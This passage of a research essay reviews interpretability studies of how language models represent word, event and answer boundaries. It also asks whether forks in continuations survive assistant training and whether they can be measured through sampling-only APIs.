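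One of their examples connects these internal units to continuations. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". These predictions showed that the model had wrongly put a word boundary before the "d", which makes the example a very small case of parsing by continuation.

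Evidence for larger units is weaker. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) separated the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 base model into a part that the earlier context predicts and a part that is new at each token. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote to have clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. But tokens in the same event are also closer together, and context changes slowly, so some of this similarity would appear without any events. GPT-5 may also have marked the boundaries with stock phrases. The researchers didn't test whether altering the predictable part changed how the model continued the story.

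In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues came closer to separating a model's internal state from the statistics of the text. They trained probes to predict the forecast of Llama's final answer from its hidden states partway through ten mathematics answers. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict Llama's forecast from the hidden states of a different model, Gemma, as it read the same words. Always guessing the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. The probes on Gemma's states had an error of 0.19, and those on Llama's own states had an error of 0.11.

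Most of the predictable information was therefore available to another model reading the text, which favours the statistical explanation. Llama's own states seem to contain some extra information, but Gemma was the smaller model and may have read the text less well. The probes predicted final answers, so the result applies only indirectly to scenes or topics.

### Do assistant models still branch?

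The training that makes an assistant's outputs less varied can raise or lower the divergence between two branches, depending on how it reduces the variety. In the earlier invented example, the patient got bad news in 90% of continuations after "head" and 20% after "hand", a divergence of 0.40 bits. If training made each branch more predictable, with bad news in 99% and 2% of continuations, the divergence would rise to 0.89 bits. If training instead made happy endings more likely in both branches, with bad news in 10% and 2%, the divergence would fall to 0.02 bits, too small to distinguish the boundary from noise.

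Forks survive this kind of training, since all the models in the two forking-token experiments had gone through some form of it. But those experiments didn't include the corresponding base models, so they can't show how many forks the training removed. When the outcome was certain from the start, as in the coin task, no answer had a change point.

Some studies avoid such cases by design. Bogdan and colleagues tested a model on 1,000 problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For an experiment on judging job applicants, Macar and colleagues picked a model whose decisions varied, and write that their approach "hinges on variability". These results show that resampling works where a model is undecided, but provide little evidence of how often that happens.

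All of these experiments also resample text that a model wrote. A story by a person may contain sentences that an assistant would rarely produce, which could weaken the effect. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other contexts, into a model's reasoning, its decisions changed much less than when they used sentences it had generated at that point. An assistant may also comment on an unfinished story instead of continuing it, unless the user can make it continue the text directly.

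Limited access to token probabilities is a further obstacle. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) tracks forks in a text by sampling 20 continuations at each position through Anthropic's API, which doesn't provide those probabilities. A program can still compare the outcomes of different branches this way, but it has to find the plausible alternatives by sampling. Twenty samples will miss a token with 5% probability about 36% of the time and a twist with 1% probability about 82% of the time.
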